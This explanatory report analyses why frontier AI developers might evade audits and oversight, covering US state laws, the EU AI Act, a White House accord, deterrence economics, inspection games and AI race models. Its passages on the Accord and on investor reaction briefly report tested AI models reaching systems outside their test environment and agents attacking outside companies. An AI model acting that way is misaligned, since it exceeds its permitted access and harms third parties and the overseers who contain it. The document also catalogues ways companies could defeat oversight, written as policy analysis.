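# Incentives to evade audit and oversight in AI development under competition and crisis

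## What AI audits and oversight require, and what counts as evasion

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models that write software, answer questions and increasingly operate computers without a person approving each step. The same abilities can help someone break into a network or build a weapon, and a model may also do things its maker didn't intend. Many governments, customers and researchers therefore want someone other than the maker to check what the models can do and how the companies handle the dangers. But the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, are racing each other for customers and investment. A check can delay them by weeks, expose trade secrets or make a bad result public, so even people who support checks can be tempted to evade them.

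Oversight is any arrangement that lets someone outside the development team see, question or stop its work. Boards of directors, auditors and regulators all exercise it. An audit is one form of oversight, in which someone not responsible for the work makes a structured check of whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Auditors may rely on evaluations, but they also examine the organisation, for instance by checking who received the test results and whether that person had the authority to delay a launch.

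### The checks on a single release

Imagine a developer that finishes training a model in January 2028 and wants to sell access to it from 1 March.

The first step is evaluation, in which the developer's staff test whether the model can give expert help with a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack unaided. The developer may also bring in a third-party evaluator, which runs its own tests with whatever access the developer grants. The developer decides how long testing lasts. Delay becomes serious when a test goes badly, because engineers must then build a safeguard and test again, and nobody can predict how many rounds that will take.

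Meanwhile an internal audit team, separate from the testers, compares the testing with the company's safety framework, the published policy that states which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The internal audit can run alongside the testing and adds little time unless it finds a gap. External auditors ask the company similar questions. Illinois will require an external audit every year from 2028, but that audit covers the company's compliance rather than any particular model, so the March launch need not wait for it.

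In a regulatory inspection, an official with legal powers demands documents or tests the model. The European Commission has such powers. California's law grants none. Developers there send documents to the state, and the main public report on a new model may appear on the day of release. The federal government asks for more time than any of these state laws, but compliance is voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. If the imagined developer agreed, and began the 30 days only on its planned launch date, it would launch on 31 March, or on 30 May under the earlier drafts.

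So the developer can decline the longest fixed wait in this calendar. The rest of the delay depends on how long the company tests and how it responds to a bad result, and outsiders have little control over either. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for a profession of AI auditors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. They grade audits on four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

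### The law in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers that follow a common template. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control.

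California's SB 53 came first, and its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows what the template requires. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. It must report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties.

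New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds a form of registration. Large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

Illinois went further with a law that will require independent verification. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with laws under which developers assess and disclose their own risks, among which the law firm counts parts of the European Union's AI Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the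 work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. The auditor must also report material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This audit has two limits. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor also judges only whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, chiefly the duty to publish a framework and follow it, not whether the model is safe to release.

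The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require providers to restrict or withdraw models, and impose fines.

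The state entries below come from the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the last row from the AI Act.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No | $1 million per violation |
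| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Every year from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No, but the Commission may evaluate models itself | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

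A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover faces a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois and $600 million in the EU.

### The White House Accord

The main federal instrument is a promise called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The one-page text is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only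 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. In the months before the signing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

The Accord, quoted at length in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, sets out "four layers of controls and audits". First, each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), during training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team is to make sure the controls work and someone fixes the problems they reveal. Third, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent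 committee of the board is to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company resolves the problems they find.

Compared with the imagined release, the Accord covers evaluation, internal audit and external audit, but gives the company's own directors the role an inspector might have. Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review notes that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The Accord also does not say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how the auditor should test or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. It does say that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

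Deadlines followed two months later, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX on 3 December. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, replaced xAI on the list. According to the White House statement, reported by Reuters (CNA, 2026), the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. By the same date they are to announce a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

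The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because an audit needs a stated standard. The reported timetable also sets no date by which an auditor must finish an audit or a company must publish the results. Even so, if the companies keep to the timetable, they will have outside auditors under contract a full year before Illinois can require them.

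On a plain reading of SB 53, the promise may also have some legal force in California. The statute forbids large developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so one that falsely announced it had met the Accord's terms could be in violation. Missing the deadline without saying anything would not violate this rule.

### Degrees of evasion

Evasion is conduct that defeats the purpose of a check, and much of it is legal. It includes breaking a rule, complying only in form, withholding information, and weakening a promise when it would constrain whoever made it.

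Open violation is the easiest kind of evasion to recognise, though it may be hard to prove. For example, a large developer might release a model in California without publishing a transparency report, or learn of a reportable incident and never tell the state.

Compliance in form only is harder to identify. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not set those thresholds. A company could publish a framework so vague that no test result would ever trigger action, and then follow it faithfully. The statute also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that breaks its own framework violates the law, and a framework with few commitments is difficult to break.

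Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on the premises, in order to protect trade secrets and security. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they could equally keep an auditor from piecing together a damaging history from several hundred documents. Latham & Watkins advises developers to start writing such protocols into their contracts with auditors well in advance. Because a contract written for honest reasons might look the same as one written to hide something, better evidence is whether the company relaxes the terms when an auditor explains why a particular record matters, or tightens them when the questions become more probing.

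Whether a disclosure is late depends on when the reporting period starts. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A manager who postpones an internal inquiry until after a launch also postpones the start of the reporting period, so the state receives the report too late for it to affect the release.

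A developer can also weaken a commitment just before it would apply. Suppose the imagined company's framework says that it will not release a model that scores above a certain level on a test of biological knowledge, and in February its new model does. The company raises the level, launches on 1 March and posts the new framework with a justification two weeks later. SB 53 allows 30 days for that posting, so the company has met the publication rule, but it has avoided the limit just when the limit would have blocked a release. Some revisions are legitimate, since tests go out of date and early thresholds were partly guesses. A revision is suspicious when it comes just after a model exceeds the limit and relies on a justification that nobody inside the company had offered before the result came in.

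Opposing a rule before it applies is usually lawful, and it isn't evasion because there is not yet a duty to evade. While SB 53 was still a bill, amendments cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. They also removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. As a result, under the enacted law, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. If a developer doesn't report a theft that hurt nobody, it seems wrong to call that evasion of the reporting rule, because the rule doesn't cover such a theft, even if the public might have wanted to know about it.

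A developer can read a rule differently from its regulator without evading it. California requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. Engineers who adjust a model every week may sincerely consider each change minor, while a regulator may find that six months of changes add up to a substantial modification. The state's ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but the exemption does not cover failing to publish a report or violating the framework. A company's reading is more likely to be honest if the company announced it before anything depended on it and kept to it when that was expensive, though outsiders will often lack the records to check.

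## When skipping an audit pays: the economics of deterrence

A company tempted to delay a report or raise a limit in its own framework can weigh what it would gain against what it might lose, as in any other business decision. The standard version of this comparison comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 and later reprinted as Becker (1974). Becker, an economist, assumed that people break a rule when they expect more benefit from breaking it than from using their time and money in some other way. In his account, offenders differ from everyone else in the costs and benefits they face, not necessarily in their motives.

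Suppose an offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum f. If U(x) is the value a person puts on a sum x, the expected value of the offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk, this is Y − pf, so the offence pays whenever Y is larger than pf.

A company can lose more than a fine, so it helps to add two terms. Skipping an audit pays when

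G > pF + R + L

where G is the gain from skipping it, p is the detection probability (the chance that someone discovers the violation and proves it), and F is the fine. R is the loss of reputation the company expects, and L is the compensation it expects to owe to people its product harms.

A company indifferent to risk would see a 1% chance of a $100 million fine as no worse than a certain fine of $1 million. Governments have a reason to prefer the rare, large fine, because inspectors cost money while a fine only moves money from the offender to the treasury. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the state could minimise the total cost of crime by making detection extremely rare and punishment extremely severe. But he added that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. The studies he cited, of seven serious crimes in American states,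 found that the probability of conviction usually affected offending more than the severity of the sentence did. People who commit such crimes are a poor guide to how AI companies behave, but the finding is some reason to doubt that a large fine can replace inspection.

### How competition, urgency and money change the terms

Competition mainly raises G. If a developer has no close rival, its customers will probably wait three weeks for a new model, so the delay postpones revenue but loses little of it. If a rival already sells something similar, some customers will leave and a few won't come back. The effect on reputation is harder to predict, because customers can punish an exposed company only if they have somewhere better to go. Exposure therefore does more damage when a rival has a clean record than when everyone skips audits. Rivals also have the skill to notice a missing safeguard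 and a motive to publicise it, which raises p unless they have the same thing to hide. The inequality takes rivals' behaviour as given, an assumption that race models drop.

Urgency weakens deterrence because a company collects the gain from an early launch within weeks but may not pay a fine until years later, after an investigation and appeals. A company that needs cash now will give that distant fine little weight. Hurried work also tends to leave fewer records for an investigator to find. In an emergency, the authorities may want the model themselves. If a government needed an AI system to repair its networks after a cyberattack, the official who would normally insist on an audit would be under pressure to waive it, and both p and F would fall.

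Large sums of money raise G, because each day of delay holds up more revenue. They can also raise R, because a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid bad news. But it can avoid bad news either by passing its audits or by hiding the ones it failed.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. It still made an operating loss of $567 million. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, about half of it before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. About $69.8 billion of that is due in the 12 months after 30 September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay its existing bills.

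Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most on record. It was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, but Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

OpenAI is in a tighter position. Its quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter, and it is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having put off its own share offering until 2027 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently). It regained ground on Anthropic partly by cutting prices. Its adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI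 провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A rough calculation in onvista's *OpenAI* (2026), a German investor commentary, puts its payment obligations up to 2030 at $750 billion. If revenue grew by 40% a year, the company would take in $746 billion over the same period, which would not quite cover those obligations, let alone its other expenses.

Mills (2026) concludes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that speed is far more lucrative than caution, because companies with such valuations must keep offering better models to justify them. These figures show why a delay that would have been a nuisance in 2023 is now very expensive, though they are not evidence that any company has skipped a check for the money.

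### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration, suppose an audit would delay a launch and the delay would cost Anthropic 2% of its third-quarter revenue, or a little under two days' sales. Skipping the audit would then gain the company $340 million, assuming for now that it brings no reputational damage or liability.

The $1 million maximum for a first violation in Illinois cannot deter this at any detection probability, because a company certain to be caught would still come out $339 million ahead. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, could deter it. At the third-quarter rate, annual turnover would be $68 billion, and 3% of that is $2.04 billion. Since the $340 million gain is one-sixth of that fine, the company does better to comply once the detection probability exceeds one in six.

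The EU may use a different turnover base from this one, and for a company growing this fast the difference could determine whether the fine deters. If the European Commission used the previous year's turnover, and that year had consisted of four quarters like Anthropic's third quarter of 2025, turnover would be $5.6 billion and the maximum fine $168 million. That is less than the gain, so even certain detection would fail to deter. With these percentages, the maximum fine is smaller than the gain for any company whose revenue has grown more than sixfold since the base year. A slow investigation could raise the maximum fine above the gain if the base were the year before the decision rather than the year before the violation.

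The threshold also depends on other assumptions. The $340 million is revenue, and a company that loses sales also saves some computing costs. If only half of it were profit, a detection probability of one in twelve would be enough. But a company that discounts the future at 30% a year would treat a $2.04 billion fine three years away as worth about $930 million today, which would raise the threshold to 37%. The Commission might also impose much less than the maximum fine.

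Reputation could outweigh all of this. One per cent of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading is $17.5 billion. If exposure cost shareholders that much, a 2% chance of detection would be enough to make skipping the audit unprofitable, even without a fine. It is unclear whether exposure would cost that much. In July, Anthropic disclosed that agents it was testing had attacked outside companies, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Investors still bought its shares in record amounts in November. But Anthropic reported that incident itself, and investors might react more harshly to one that somebody else uncovered.

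### When the inspector also chooses

The calculation treats p as fixed, but in practice an inspector decides how often to inspect based on how much wrongdoing they expect to find. Game theorists call this situation the inspection game. Its best-known result is the title of Tsebelis (1990), *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

In the simplest version, a company chooses whether to violate a rule, and an inspector decides whether to inspect without knowing what the company chose. A violation gains the company g, but the company pays a fine F if the inspector inspects and finds it. An inspection costs the inspector c, and catching a violation brings the inspector a reward b, which could be money, promotion or the satisfaction of preventing harm.

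| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | Company: g − F; inspector: b − c | Company: g; inspector: 0 |
| Company complies | Company: 0; inspector: −c | Company: 0; inspector: 0 |

If the fine exceeds the gain from violating, and the reward for catching a violation exceeds the cost of inspecting, neither side can settle on one choice. If the company always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting, and the company would start violating. If the company always violated, the inspector would always inspect, and the company would stop. In the only equilibrium, the company violates at random and the inspector inspects at random, each at a rate that gives the other no reason to change.

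If the inspector inspects with probability i, a company expects g − iF from violating and zero from complying. These are equal when **i = g/F**. If the company violates with probability v, the inspector expects vb − c from inspecting and zero from not inspecting. These are equal when **v = c/b**.

The fine affects only the inspection rate, and the violation rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. In the earlier example, g is $340 million and F is $2.04 billion, so the inspector inspects one time in six. If an inspection costs $2 million and the inspector values a catch at $20 million, the company violates 10% of the time.

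If the fine is doubled, violating at first becomes very unprofitable and companies stop. The inspectors then find nothing, see little reason to spend $2 million per inspection, and cut back. Once they inspect only one time in twelve, violating is worthwhile again, and violations climb back to 10%. The higher fine halves the number of inspections, which saves the public some money, but it leaves violations where they were and so adds no safety.

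To reduce violations in this game, a government has to make inspections cheaper or make catching a violation more valuable to the inspector. A legal right to a developer's documents would help by lowering c. Better detection would also help. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes a term for the efficiency of inspection, because an inspector may look and still miss the violation. If each inspection catches a violation only half the time, the violation rate in the example doubles to 20%. Missed violations are a concern in AI because auditors still rely heavily on what the company chooses to give them.

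The paradox holds only when the fine is already larger than the gain. With a $1 million fine and a $340 million gain, the company violates every time, whatever the inspector does. Raising the fine to just above $340 million would cut violations from 100% to 10%, and any increase beyond that would only reduce the number of inspections. If the example is roughly right, American state fines are still low enough that raising them would reduce violations.

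Later researchers have also questioned the result itself. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game with payoffs drawn from empirical studies of offending and found that severity may have an effect after all. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replaced the calculating players with limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better, so that chance plays a part and one strategy eventually dies out in each group. In their simulations, violations tended to disappear when penalties were either very high or barely larger than the gain, and violators were most likely to take over at penalties in between. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. But the simulated players can only copy, so nobody can reintroduce violations once the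 last violator has gone. A company's lawyers can think of a way around a rule without seeing a rival do it first, so the simulations are a weak reason to expect that high fines would eliminate evasion by AI developers.

The inspector can deter violations more reliably by announcing an inspection rate in advance and being bound by it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. Suppose the inspector in the example must inspect one time in five, whatever happens. Violating would then gain a company $340 million but cost it an expected $408 million in fines, so it complies. The inspector will be tempted to stop paying for inspections that find nothing, so the company has to believe that the inspector can't stop. This commitment also makes a higher fine useful again, because doubling the fine would let the inspector commit to a little more than one inspection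 in twelve and still deter violations.

A statute is one way to make the commitment credible. Illinois requires an annual audit, which sets the rate at 100%, and neither officials nor companies can lower it. The law fixes only how often audits happen, though, and auditors still decide how thorough to be. The European Commission can choose when to use its powers, which puts it closer to the original game.

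### Paying the auditor

A thorough auditor has to hire expensive staff and build new tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked in *Both Eyes Open* what kind of payment would make this worthwhile. They modelled a market in which every AI company must hire a private regulator, a licensed firm that works much like an auditor, and the government decides how to reward the regulators.

The regulator moves first and chooses whether to invest in good tools. In the main version, investing costs one unit of profit and gives the regulator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. Without that investment, it catches none. The companies see whether the regulator has invested before they choose between working safely and racing ahead. In the cases that matter most, they work safely only if it has.

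The government can pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a vigilant incentive. With the payment set at 1.2 units, the regulator's profits are as follows:

| Payment scheme | Regulator invests, so companies are safe | Regulator does not invest, so companies are unsafe |
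|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each catch | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good tools deter companies from committing violations, and a regulator that catches no violations earns nothing. It would have been better off not spending the extra money on them. The other scheme pays the regulator for deterrence, even in years when it finds no violations, and the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of the good tools.

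The simulations followed 50 regulators and 50 companies that learned by imitating successful peers. Bounties left behaviour almost the same as with no regulators. When regulators stood to lose their payment after a miss, many of them invested and companies became safer, though not completely safe. Sometimes companies grew so reliably safe that regulators relaxed, and unsafe work then returned, much as it does in the inspection game. Regulators also stop investing when companies are unsafe regardless of who is watching, because a good regulator then keeps its payment only 36% of the time and loses money. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage over direct government regulation, because spending stops where it can't change behaviour and companies in low-risk markets avoid needless restraint. In a high-risk market, however, checks would weaken when companies are most reckless.

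The scheme also depends on someone else finding the violations that the regulator missed, because otherwise nobody can take the money back. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need its own capacity to monitor advanced AI, and that nobody knows in advance what detection rate real regulators would achieve. The model also leaves out regulatory capture, in which companies find ways to reward the regulators who approve their products.

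By these standards the Illinois law is incomplete. It forbids audit fees that depend on the result, which rules out bounties and also stops a company from paying extra for a clean report. But a flat fee doesn't favour careful auditors if customers can't tell them from careless ones, and a company might even prefer a careless one. Requiring auditors to repay their fee if a violation they missed is later discovered might be compatible with the ban, because the repayment would depend on that discovery and not on the audit's conclusion. The evidence so far comes from simulations, but a field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how real pollution auditors were paid.

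### What the models leave out

These models treat a company as a single person who weighs one gain against one loss, but the people who decide whether to skip an audit have stakes of their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That alone needn't distort their judgement, since someone who owns 10% of a company also bears 10% of its fines, but a shareholder who sells before a violation comes to light keeps the gain and leaves the fine to whoever bought the shares. Stock options can also distort judgement, because they let staff buy shares at a set price, so they gain value when the share price rises but can't fall below zero when it drops. Anthropic had 1.77 billion options outstanding, according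 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date might also skip an audit that most shareholders would have wanted.

Limited liability shrinks L when the possible harm is enormous, because shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. If skipping an audit creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm to the public is $1 billion. For shareholders in a company worth $1.75 trillion, the expected loss is only $175 million, about half of what they would gain by skipping the audit in the earlier example. A company close to running out of money has even less to lose. This limit matters less for fines, at least for Anthropic, which had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could easily have paid a $2 billion fine.

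The models also largely leave out people who care about safety for its own sake. Becker included a person's willingness to break the law, but only as one of several background influences. At the AI companies, such personal motives may matter a great deal. In September 2026 Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would gladly give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. The same week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced he was quitting over the danger. Within days Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators early access to their systems. Some sceptics saw a financial motive in the calls to slow down, since both companies had rising costs and reasons to postpone their share offerings.

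Sincere concern about safety deters a company from skipping an audit more than any fine could, and it gives employees a reason to speak up when someone skips one. But a manager with the same concern may conclude that skipping the audit is safer if they believe a more reckless rival will win unless the company launches this month.

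## Models of AI races: how rivals change the choice

How much a company gains by skipping an audit depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. If it spends three weeks on testing, it loses little when a rival does the same, but it may lose the market when a more reckless rival launches at once. Race models describe this problem mathematically. Rivals choose between speed and safety, the first to finish wins a prize, and each rival's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Most of these models leave out fines and inspectors, so they isolate the effect of competition.

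### Trading safety for a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early and influential model of an AI race. Each team has some level of skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

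Suppose there are n teams, with skills spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If every team has chosen safety s, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But its AI is also slightly more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(ne).

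With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team then has a 25% chance of winning safely, compared with 50% if both had chosen full safety. Adding a third team raises the chance of disaster to 67%, while halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, spread the race over many rounds and replaced the calculating teams with a population of developers who copy whoever is doing well. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves one step per round. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves k steps, but loses everything with probability q. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize, and rivals who tie share it. If the prize is so large that the costs and income of each round hardly matter, the average payoffs per round are in these proportions:

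| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | (1 − q)k | (1 − q)k/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when q is above 1 − 1/k. But safety spreads by imitation only if safe developers also do better in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, which requires q to be above 1 − 1/(3k). If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When q is between them, every developer would prefer everyone to be safe, but unsafe work spreads anyway. When q is below 33%, the developers as a group are better off rushing, but only because these payoffs leave out harm to anyone else.

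### When slowing down together is worth more

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government making them.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face the same hazard, a yearly rate at which a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops therefore still faces the hazard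 if its rival continues past the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β.

Start with two level firms exactly at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year and discounting the future at rate r. If both pace, they advance at speed g, avoid all risk, and see their profits grow at g(α − β). To each firm this future is worth

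1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but a constant hazard λ works like an extra discount rate, because each year of profit arrives only if no disaster has happened yet. Racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. The hazard would probably rise as the firms moved further past the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the changing hazard.

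Suppose α is 60% a year, β is 40% and r is 25%, and safety advances at half of racing speed. Profits grow at 20% a year if both firms race and 10% if both pace, so pacing is better for both once the hazard exceeds 10% a year. At a hazard of 20%, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 4. At a hazard of 5%, pacing is still worth 6.7 years of profit but racing is worth 10, so both firms would reject an agreement to slow down, even though racing carries a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. Because the firms count only their own lost profits, better coordination between them would not help in that case, and anyone who wanted them to slow down would need a law.

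### Why firms may race anyway

Both firms may race even when both would be better off pacing. A firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth and is still hurt by its rival's growth, so it loses (1 − g)α, or 30% a year in the example, compared with 10% if both slowed. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing course alone, until the hazard reaches 30%.

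| Hazard when both race, per year | Better for both firms | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing | Racing |
| 10% to 30% | Pacing | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 30% | Pacing | Pacing |

In the middle range, each firm will slow down if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't. Public remarks by two chief executives fit that description. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Firms in this range can sustain pacing with a threat: each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever after any breach. The threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium.

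Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, slowing to the threshold would reduce growth only slightly, and the two cutoffs in the example would fall to 2% and 6%.

In the model, if safety starts too far behind, the leading firm races forever even if its rival would have cooperated, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave both firms exposed in the meantime. Nobody can measure how far today's developers are from this threshold, so we can't use the model to determine whether they have already passed it.

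The threat of retaliation works only if a firm can see that its rival has sped up. Developers often have stronger models in-house than they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race while appearing to pace. If the lag lasts L years, the firm has built a lead of (1 − g)L by the time its rival finds out, and it keeps this lead even if the rival then races.

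With the numbers above and a hazard of 12%, their formula implies that pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than about eight months. At a hazard of 20%, it survives a lag of up to 3.6 years, because the higher hazard also makes cheating more dangerous for the cheat. Below the 10% cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above 30% it survives regardless of the lag.

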